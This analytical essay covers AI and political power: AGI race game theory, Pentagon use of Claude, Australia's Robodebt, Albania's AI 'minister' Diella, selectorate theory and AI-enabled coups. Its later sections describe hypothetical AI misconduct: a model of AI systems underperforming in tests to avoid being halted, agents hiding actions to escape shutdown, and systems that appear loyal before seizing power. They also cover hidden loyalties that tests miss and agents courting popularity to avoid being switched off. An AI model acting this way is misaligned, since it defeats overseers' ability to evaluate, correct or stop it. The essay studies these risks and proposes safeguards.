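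Officials have reasons for caution too. A weapon that attacks its own side is a disaster for the commander who fielded it. The department evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Trump's June memorandum ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapons and annual reviews of key guidance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. Outside rules add little constraint in some places. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems used exclusively for defence (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

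### RAND's model of two rival countries

Supporters of rapid military adoption often argue that the United States must move fast because China will. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a simple model of this argument. In the model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI steadily or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

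The first country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller positive payoff, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for disasters such as losing control of an AGI.

Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings the cost *c*. It therefore pays when

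(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will incur *c* anyway. Accelerating then raises the chance of winning from *x* to 0.5 without adding any further loss, so it is always the better choice. When the inequality holds, accelerating is each country's best choice whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt like Ikaxas's, and both countries do best if both are steady.

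For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 does not.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

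Since *x* cannot fall below zero, the left-hand side cannot exceed half the difference between *A* and *B*. In this example, a shared cost above 40 would rule out a prisoner's dilemma even if accelerating guaranteed victory over a steady rival. To make the case for speed, its supporters therefore need to show not only that rivals are competing, but also that the prize is large, that accelerating greatly improves the chance of winning it, and that the added danger is small by comparison.

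### What would change the answer

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with a probability *p* that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. Until someone does, they earn smaller returns from the AI they already have. If two steady countries earn *C* each per round, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*, both can remain steady when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

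With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, steady development has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. A belief that AGI is imminent can therefore make restraint harder to sustain.

Military uses could reverse this effect. Suppose accelerating alone earns 1 *more* per round than steady development because it produces better weapons. At a 90% chance of no AGI, restraint then requires a shared loss above 25, compared with 16 in the single-round game. A long wait for AGI now favours the country that accelerates, because it has better weapons for longer.

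Countries that can respond to each other can also cooperate by each remaining steady as long as the other does, and accelerating permanently if the other accelerates. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and two steady countries earn more than two accelerating ones. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of rival firms, it also depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues stress shared methods of verification.

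The most questionable assumption is that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping it could change the result. Suppose the shared loss is 20 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Against an accelerating rival, accelerating is worth 60 − 40 = 20, and remaining steady is worth 44 − 20 = 24. Against a steady rival, accelerating is worth 56 and remaining steady is worth 60. Remaining steady is better in both cases, even without an agreement. For accidents caused by divergent goals, this version seems more realistic because each country's system can fail separately.

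Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. As in the races between firms, a country that thinks the danger is tiny may accelerate regardless. In September Michael dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The analysis could also include a latecomer's advantage, and small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country that hurried.

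In the model, each country is also a single decision-maker that directs its companies. The Anthropic dispute shows that this is far from reality. The department pushed out a supplier whose AI model Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", and spent months replacing it. Michael says the replacements are better, which may be true, but the decision is hard to explain by a need for speed alone, and control over the supplier also mattered.

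Rivalry with China is a stronger argument for lifting Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons than for lifting its limit on mass surveillance of Americans. A country whose weapons need human approval might lose to one whose weapons don't, so there is at least a military argument for autonomous weapons, provided the model is reliable enough to use. Mass surveillance of Americans would do little to help the United States reach AGI first (in RAND's terms, it leaves *x* unchanged), so it has to be justified on other grounds.

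## Officials who handed decisions to machines: Robodebt and Albania's AI minister

The officials behind Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on welfare, had to explain its failures at a public inquiry, which officials who deploy secret military systems may never have to do. Robodebt was a fixed rule for comparing two sets of records. It had no goals of its own, so it is evidence about officials and the checks on them rather than about artificial agents. In September 2025, Albania's government went further, at least in name, by announcing that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and oversee public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts.

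### How averaging produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and it began as a pilot that year, according to the later Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

People on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only a total for the year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the year and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

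Mia is an invented casual worker, and the benefit rules here are simplified. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. Then a shop hires her. She stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each.

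| Mia's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would have the same tax record as Mia, but really would owe A$5,850. Only payslips or bank statements could show the difference. Staff could previously ask the employer for these records, but under Robodebt recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter, the averaged figure became their debt.

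### The savings and the legal advice

The 2015 budget included well over A$1 billion in expected savings from the scheme. At the scheme's peak, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. Much of the efficiency came from removing the staff work that would have caught errors like the one in Mia's case.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned officials that averaging did not fit the law, which required benefits to be calculated fortnight by fortnight. An early briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later said it would not. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, found that by failing to ask what had changed, Morrison had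 allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected that finding.

AAP's *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'* reported that Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" behind the programme. The New Daily (2023) also reported evidence that public servants had ignored serious questions about its legality. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version, which would have been much harder to ignore.

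The officials who had read the advice all but knew they were deploying an illegal scheme. A minister who saw only the cabinet proposal could honestly have thought it was legal. The savings were in the budget from the start, so anyone who raised the problem later would also have had to explain how to replace the money.

Most of the savings expected from Robodebt never arrived. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, later spoke of more than 500,000 victims, according to Mortgage Business. The government had to refund more than A$700 million. The settlement, reached in 2020, was valued at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was new compensation. In September 2025 the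 government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

### Why it lasted for years

Journalists began reporting false debts soon after the department automated the scheme in 2016, and other checks followed within months.

| When | Who acted | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2016 | The press | The government changed some letters and procedures but continued averaging |
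| March 2017 | A tribunal that hears welfare appeals | It ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, which helped only the person who had appealed |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies | The Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and its letters but did not rule on whether it was legal |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee | It recommended suspending the scheme, and the government refused |
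| May 2019 | Voters | They re-elected the government |
| November 2019 | The Federal Court | It declared one woman's debt unlawful, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone |

The tribunal had correctly identified the legal problem two years and eight months before the court did. But it did not publish decisions of this kind, and they did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that covered everyone. The department didn't appeal, so it lost individual cases and kept sending letters.

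The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information, and Holmes found that they had misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Ombudsman's report then helped the government, because ministers could point out that an independent body had examined the scheme and not called it illegal. The press found the victims early, but victims took a risk by speaking to journalists. One minister's office gave reporters personal information about people who had complained, which Holmes called an abuse of power. The minister rejected the finding.

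A court could force the government to stop, but somebody had to bring a case and keep it going. Few people can pay a lawyer to dispute a A$4,000 debt, particularly if they have recently been unemployed. In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took on the case of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt and cancelled it, which left little for a judge to decide. The government conceded the case of a second client, Deanna Amato, who had a debt of about A$3,000, and the court made the order with the government's agreement.

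Elections did even less to stop the scheme. A new government took office in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission that August, almost three years after averaging had ended. The Commission heard 115 witnesses, and its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended civil and criminal investigations of individuals. The chapter became public nearly two and a half years later, after the investigations were complete.

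Robodebt's calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to check, so people could see what was wrong with Mia's debt without access to source code. If officials use a system whose reasoning is hard to follow, a tribunal may not be able to identify the error, and a department that wants to delay will have better excuses.

### What Albania announced

Diella began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. A later version had a voice and appeared as a woman in traditional dress. The state IT agency, AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI.

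On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to the Tirana Times (2025). A bribe-proof official would be valuable in Albania, where corruption in public contracts is a long-standing problem and an obstacle to joining the European Union.

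The legal documents and the software were much more modest.

| Announcement | What was in place |
|---|---|
| An AI member of the cabinet | The president's decree appointed a 16-member cabinet without Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" |
| An AI system that oversees all tenders | In October 2025 the public could see a chatbot that gave simple answers, and in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained its role in tenders |
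| Tenders free of human influence | Rama later said that a human commission would make the final decision |

The first two rows draw largely on DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) and IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The government credited Diella with helping people obtain more than 36,000 documents by mid-2025, but the existing e-Albania software still produced them.

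Rama gave the fullest description of the planned procurement system in a speech published by the Albanian Government. He said Diella would replace human operators in collecting and processing the data for each tender, and a commission would then use that information to decide. Every step would leave a record that anyone could check by hand. He also said a very high percentage of the workflow already needed no human intervention, but he gave no figure. Tirfax News reported that he had promised at an earlier event that procurement would be 95% "AI-powered" by 2026.

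If the system works as he described, the commission keeps its legal power but may lose much of its influence. Albania runs thousands of procurements a year, and a busy commission that gets all its information from one system has little basis for disagreeing with it. Approving its suggestions would also be quicker. Like Robodebt, the system would leave plenty of evidence, but its records would help only if someone had the time to read them and the authority to act on what they found.

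### How to rig a tender with an honest machine

A computer that scores bids cannot take a bribe, but someone has to choose the criteria it uses. Suppose two companies bid to build a road, and the government scores each from 0 to 100 on price and on experience.

| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 50 | 74 | 70 |
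| Company B | 60 | 90 | 72 | 75 |

An official who wants Company B to win can simply set the weight at 50%. The machine then applies the rule correctly, and its record shows no favouritism. Both weights are defensible, so an auditor would need to know why the official chose 50%. Automation can remove some opportunities for corruption, such as a clerk changing scores afterwards, but it can also give bidders more reason to bribe the people who write the criteria.

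The people who control the software could also manipulate its decisions. After prosecutors accused the agency behind Diella of corruption, people asked whether its developers could make it ignore certain evidence or give it false data, according to Alfapress's summary of *New York Times* reporting. A hidden instruction of this kind would make the system diverge from what the public wants, but it would be doing what its controller intended. The remedy is independent control of the people who run the system, and better AI training would not help.

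A law in force since March 2024 gave AI functions in Albanian procurement a legal basis, according to the European Movement in Albania, a pro-European policy organisation. But Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, written for the same organisation, that the government's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations needed for safe use.

### What the government gained

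The announcement made headlines around the world before Diella had overseen any tenders. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, described it as a seemingly bold attempt to showcase innovation. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and Rama linked Diella to that goal, saying that once the procurement system was running, "no EU Mediterranean country can accuse us of lacking integrity". A year later, he presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

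Diella also helped Rama at home. When parliament met on 18 September 2025 to debate his new government's programme, Rama played a video speech by Diella. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The 82 members of Rama's party approved the government without the usual debate. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the disputed May election. It is unclear whether Rama planned this, and the opposition might have disrupted the session even without the video.

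Rama's government has also made procurement reforms that did not involve Diella. In the same speech about the new system, Rama cited a monitoring report that ranked Albania's procurement first in the Western Balkans. He also said he had moved purchasing from the ministries to a central body. If corruption falls in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the software contributed, and the government will have an incentive to credit Diella.

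### The lawsuits and the investigation

Opposition leader Sali Berisha said his party would challenge the president's decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The legal objection is that a minister must be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and take responsibility. The decree partly avoids this objection because it gives Diella no cabinet seat and puts Rama in charge. Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was "not really part of the government". If so, there may be no appointment to strike down, although the government continued to call Diella a minister.

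The actor Anila Bisha brought a different case. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she had lent her face and voice to the e-Albania assistant but says she never agreed to their use for a virtual minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

The criminal investigation is more damaging. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, according to the Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. The director and deputy face charges, but IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone.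 The contracts under suspicion do not cover Diella's development.

The case badly weakens the claim that software puts tenders beyond the reach of dishonest officials, because the agency that would run the software is accused of rigging them. Human prosecutors with the power to make arrests exposed the alleged scheme. The case does not show that Diella is corrupt, and it can even be read as encouraging, because the government had not interfered with the investigation, as the legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj, quoted by Alfapress, noted.

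### Who can make an official pay

Ministers expected Robodebt to save money, while Diella brought Rama immediate prestige. Both systems also made a political choice look like a calculation. A letter stating a precise debt looks like arithmetic even when the assumption behind it is false. Similarly, a tender score can look fair even when someone has chosen the weights to favour a friend.

Handing decisions to a machine can also make blame hard to assign. In Australia, ministers could say that they relied on their departments, and the departments could say that recipients had failed to supply their payslips. Albania's decree is better because it names Rama as responsible for Diella, but being responsible for the system does not necessarily make him liable for a particular contract. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law does not define who is legally accountable for an AI system's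 actions. If a bad company wins a tender, the commission can say that it relied on Diella's information, and AKSHI can reply that the commission made the decision.

Elections are a weak remedy when a decision harms relatively few voters. Even if all 433,000 people in the Australian class action had been enrolled to vote in 2019, they would have made up less than 3% of the electoral roll. If half of them already opposed the government and one in five of the others switched sides because of Robodebt, about 43,000 votes would have moved. That is an average of fewer than 300 in each of the country's 151 electorates, enough to matter only in the closest contests. Many Australians also approved of being tough on welfare debts, and the scheme may have won the government votes until its faults were widely known. The number of supporters a ruler needs, and who they are, therefore matters more than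 the number of people a decision harms.

A rigged tender costs each taxpayer too little to change many votes. The losing bidders are even fewer than Robodebt's victims, but they have money, lawyers and a strong reason to appeal. Prosecutors in the Albanian investigation suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

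## Whether the need for popular support restrains AI agents

The Australian government did not need the votes of Robodebt's victims, but it still needed millions of people to do things for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes what states get from their citizens: taxes, labour, soldiers, and officials who carry out orders and sometimes refuse them. Even a dictator who never holds an election needs most of these. People can therefore restrain a ruler by withholding approval, through votes and protests, or cooperation, through strikes, desertion and refused orders.

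The *popularity constraint* is the limit that needing other people's support or cooperation places on a power-holder. It might stop restraining a human ruler whose AI systems can do what followers used to do. Whether it would restrain an AI agent with divergent goals and some power of its own is a separate question, because such an agent may not need people for the same reasons a ruler does.

### The price of loyalty

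Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several colleagues, explains what leaders do by how many supporters they cannot do without. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the model of the AGI race, is a different researcher.) Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into nested groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give these examples:

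| | Selectorate | Winning coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Adult citizens | A majority or plurality of voters |
| One-party state | Party members | The central committee |
| Military junta | Officers | A critical group of generals and colonels |
| Monarchy | Nobles and clergy | A critical group of barons and bishops |

Leaders keep a coalition loyal with *private goods*, which only its members receive, such as cash or opportunities for corruption, and *public goods*, which benefit everyone, such as courts and clean water. If a leader provides *g* units of public goods at price *p* each and gives *z* units of private goods to each of *W* supporters, the total cost is *pg* + *Wz*. Each new supporter adds *z* to the cost of private goods, while the cost of public goods stays the same.

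Suppose a unit of public goods costs 100 and the leader has a revenue of 10,000. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure a supporter's satisfaction as √*g* + √*z*, where *g* is the amount of public goods and *z* is the amount of private goods each supporter receives, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If each of the leader's *W* supporters demands a satisfaction of 10, the leader spends the least by setting √*g* to 10*W*/(100 + *W*) and making up the rest with private goods.

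| Size of the winning coalition | Spent on public goods | Spent on private goods | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 826 | 9,091 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,264 | 826 | 909 |

The leader with 1,000 supporters spends a hundred times as much on public goods as the leader with 10, despite being no more generous. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they are much better off under the leader with the larger coalition. The example leaves out two parts of the full theory: a rival's best offer determines what supporters demand, and public goods also increase tax revenue.

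Supporters may stay loyal to a bad leader because a rival cannot credibly promise to keep them on. If the rival draws 10 essential supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a defector has only a 1% chance of a lasting place, compared with 50% if the coalition has 500 members. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* call the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size the loyalty norm. When this ratio is low, a leader can keep the coalition loyal with smaller rewards.

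In a talk published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita showed that from 1970 to 2021 countries with larger winning coalitions had more public goods and less corruption. This is a correlation and relies on his team's own estimates of coalition size. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson question whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful ideas in autocracies with no formal institutions for choosing the next leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks adds that members of a small coalition often have their own power bases, so they may not lose everything when the leader falls.

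The theory is still useful for thinking about AI because it is based on how many people a leader needs, whatever their legal status. If machines replaced 990 of the 1,000 essential supporters in the example, the leader could cut public goods from 8,264 to 83 without changing the constitution. In a democracy, a majority of voters would remain essential as long as elections decided who governed. But elections decide this only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and a ruler might be able to replace some of them.

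### Why rulers ever shared power

This theory holds that leaders always prefer a smaller coalition, so it is puzzling that any extended the vote. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews research on how democracies arose and finds three explanations persuasive.

Rulers needed large armies, which were easier to raise if soldiers received political rights in return. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Economic growth also often reduced inequality, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters who wanted to tax them. Von Knebel points out a weakness in the argument about workers: education takes decades to pay off, and no single factory owner would have gained much from it.

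He is more sceptical of the theory that rulers gave way because they feared an armed population. Countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that a revolt doesn't have to succeed to deter a ruler, as long as crushing it would be expensive.

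His evidence is stronger against the importance of guns than against the importance of fear of revolt in general. He concentrates on transitions that rulers led or helped along and mostly leaves out revolutions, which makes fear look less important than it may have been. He also quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gives popular uprisings more weight. He argues that a leader who expects one may survive longer by widening the coalition, and calls Jerry Rawlings of Ghana the classic example.

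Automation could weaken all three explanations von Knebel accepts. Drones reduce the need for conscripts, AI reduces the need for skilled workers, and inequality may rise if a few companies own the machines. He also thinks AI could help autocracies process enough information to plan their economies well, which the Soviet Union never managed to do.

A country might keep its democracy after the original reasons for it are gone. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote away from anyone. But its government still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so this shows only that a democracy can survive losing one of those reasons.

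Democracies might also survive because they do better than their rivals. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. The evidence on innovation is mixed. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies generally less innovative in technology, while other studies found no link. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide much data, and that its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes over the same period.

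### Governments that live on oil

Oil states show how a government that doesn't need its citizens' work can have less reason to allow them political freedoms. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a government's income consists of taxes, which depend on productive citizens, and "free" resources such as oil revenue and foreign aid. Free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. A government that depends on oil has much less reason to accept that risk than one that depends on taxes.

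They tested this by looking at how governments responded to the threat of revolution. Those with oil or aid money tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the comparison to AI. If machines do most of the work in an economy, a state can raise its revenue from them and no longer needs healthy, educated and cooperative workers. The ties loosen gradually, and nobody has to plan it:

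| What a state needs | How people can withhold it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Working less, moving away, evading tax | Most revenue could come from automated companies |
| Labour | Strikes | AI systems could keep services running |
| Soldiers | Refusing to enlist or to fire | Autonomous weapons need fewer people |
| Officials | Objecting, leaking, resigning | Software could carry out decisions without asking |

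*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the obvious remedy, taxing the automated companies and sharing the money among citizens, moves the burden from the economy to the state. People would depend on a government that did not need them, rather than on employers who did. The payments could be generous and last for decades, but if a government decided to cut them, people without jobs could not stop it by striking.

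The Gulf states may show what such a future would look like. Von Knebel notes that their governments provide services to citizens to consolidate power, and he thinks such autocracies might be the most stable of all because they would be genuinely popular. Popular support would then do little to restrain whoever governs.

The comparison has limits. Oil owners cannot move their oil fields to escape taxes, so they have more to fear from democracy than owners of mobile wealth, who can leave if voters try to take too much. A data centre is as immobile as an oil well, but the company that owns it can move its software and its next investment abroad. Norway also shows that finding oil need not destroy a well-established democracy.

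### When nobody is left to refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the extreme case of a small group using AI to take over a country. Today, such a group needs soldiers to obey it, officials to run the state and workers to stay at their jobs, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed only the group's leader, the group would need hardly anyone else.

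Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If obedient AI systems replace 15 of the officials, it succeeds about 59% of the time, and if they replace all 20, it always succeeds. Real refusals aren't independent, since an official who refuses may encourage others to do the same, or may be arrested, which could deter them. But fewer people still means fewer chances for someone to object.

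The same arithmetic can also protect the public. If all 20 posts used a model that reliably refused illegal orders, the order would never succeed. Human officials are an imperfect safeguard, as Robodebt showed. The outcome depends on how developers train the systems that replace officials and who can change that training.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because military and government systems will attract heavy scrutiny. But it worries that leaders have reasons to want loyal systems even if they don't plan to seize power, and that a crisis may rush the decision. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. Forethought also worries that someone inside a developer could give systems a hidden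 loyalty that tests do not detect, or reserve the most capable systems for a few people.

The argument requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons development, and institutions that rely on it, but the AI need not share the leader's goals. A leader might replace people with systems that only appear loyal. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on them could succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. By then the leader would have dismissed many of the people who could have noticed the problem and helped correct it.

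#### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether they do. It says developers should also audit models and their training data for hidden loyalties, protect them even from the company's own senior executives, and share advanced capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

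The Pentagon already buys AI from several companies. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would be compatible with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. It would be harder to settle who decides what is lawful when a model refuses an order that a commander considers lawful.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some, such as legislative oversight, are beyond one person's control, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards early on, because none of them can be sure who would end up in control.

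### Autocrats have trouble with AI too

AI has not made existing autocrats independent of public opinion. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any system for predicting who is dangerous forces a ruler to choose between angering many innocent people by flagging them and missing real opponents.

A system that scans a population for active opponents will flag mostly innocent people, because opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

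Even a government with some of the world's most extensive surveillance can give way to public anger on a major policy, as China's did over its pandemic controls. The country's health code app gave people a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at the restrictions spread, demonstrations broke out across the country that November, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. Economic strain also contributed to that decision, and the authorities detained some of the protesters.

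Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not stop women from defying it or prevent mass protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

This evidence counts against the idea that surveillance alone makes a ruler safe. It is weaker evidence against Forethought's argument, because the Iranian government survived by finding people who were willing to shoot, and a government with armed machines might not need such people.

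Anastasopoulos and Lian also go too far when they call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". If a second, independent check were also 99% accurate, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Independent checks are hard to find, but cheap AI labour makes it easier to investigate each alarm. False alarms also anger people, but a government can tolerate far more of them if machines do the work it would otherwise need those people to do.

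### Why an AI agent might seek approval

Human leaders care about approval because they want to be re-elected, fear punishment and need helpers. None of these motives obviously applies to an AI agent.

Models face something like re-election, since customers choose between them and developers retire the ones that do badly. For most current models, this pressure works through selection, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, rather than through any effort by the model. An agent with longer-term objectives might also try to stay in use. The need for approval would then restrain it, but only in behavior people could see and only while it needed their permission to keep running.

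An agent has no savings or family to lose, but its developer can punish it in a sense by retraining it, restricting it or shutting it down. The threat deters the agent only if its objectives give it a reason to avoid these outcomes, and such an agent can also avoid them by hiding what it does.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows how the threat of a shutdown can backfire. In its model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was, so such an AI has a reason to do badly in tests. If continuing to run is worth *V* to the AI, and tests detect concealment with probability *η*, it benefits from hiding its ability whenever it gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* by doing so. With a *V* of 10 and a 60% chance of detection, the AI hides its ability if it gives up less than 4.

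In the model, if highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide their ability, including those whose goals match people's. Concealment is therefore not evidence of divergent goals. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone. AI companies' capability thresholds usually require stronger safeguards before they require a halt, which gives an AI less reason to hide its ability.

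The need for helpers applies most directly to an AI agent, because it arises whenever the agent has an objective it cannot achieve alone, even if the agent does not seek office or fear punishment.

### What an AI agent needs from people

An AI agent that sought power would need many resources from the human world. Carlsmith lists computing power, money, factories and laboratories among the things that could limit it. Chip factories take years to build, and new technology often requires physical experiments. Large facilities are hard to hide and need electricity, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Carlsmith adds that an agent could outperform any individual and still lose to an organisation with good tools.

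These needs give people power over an agent, but the agent doesn't have to be popular to meet them. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats among the ways to obtain human labour. A technician who repairs a data centre doesn't have to approve of the system running in it, or even know which system that is. An agent's dependence on people protects them only if they know they are helping it and can refuse together, because otherwise it can find another technician.

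Popularity could also make an agent harder to correct. GPT-4o's fans delayed its retirement, apparently without the model seeking their support. An agent that did seek support could try to make itself useful or lovable to enough people that its operator would hesitate to switch it off. It would then have supporters, much as a politician does, but would need to please only those who could protect it.

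#### Backlash after failures

People can also withdraw their support after something goes wrong. Carlsmith thinks that serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that this response could prevent a catastrophe. Societies have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and governments have largely prevented human cloning for ethical reasons.

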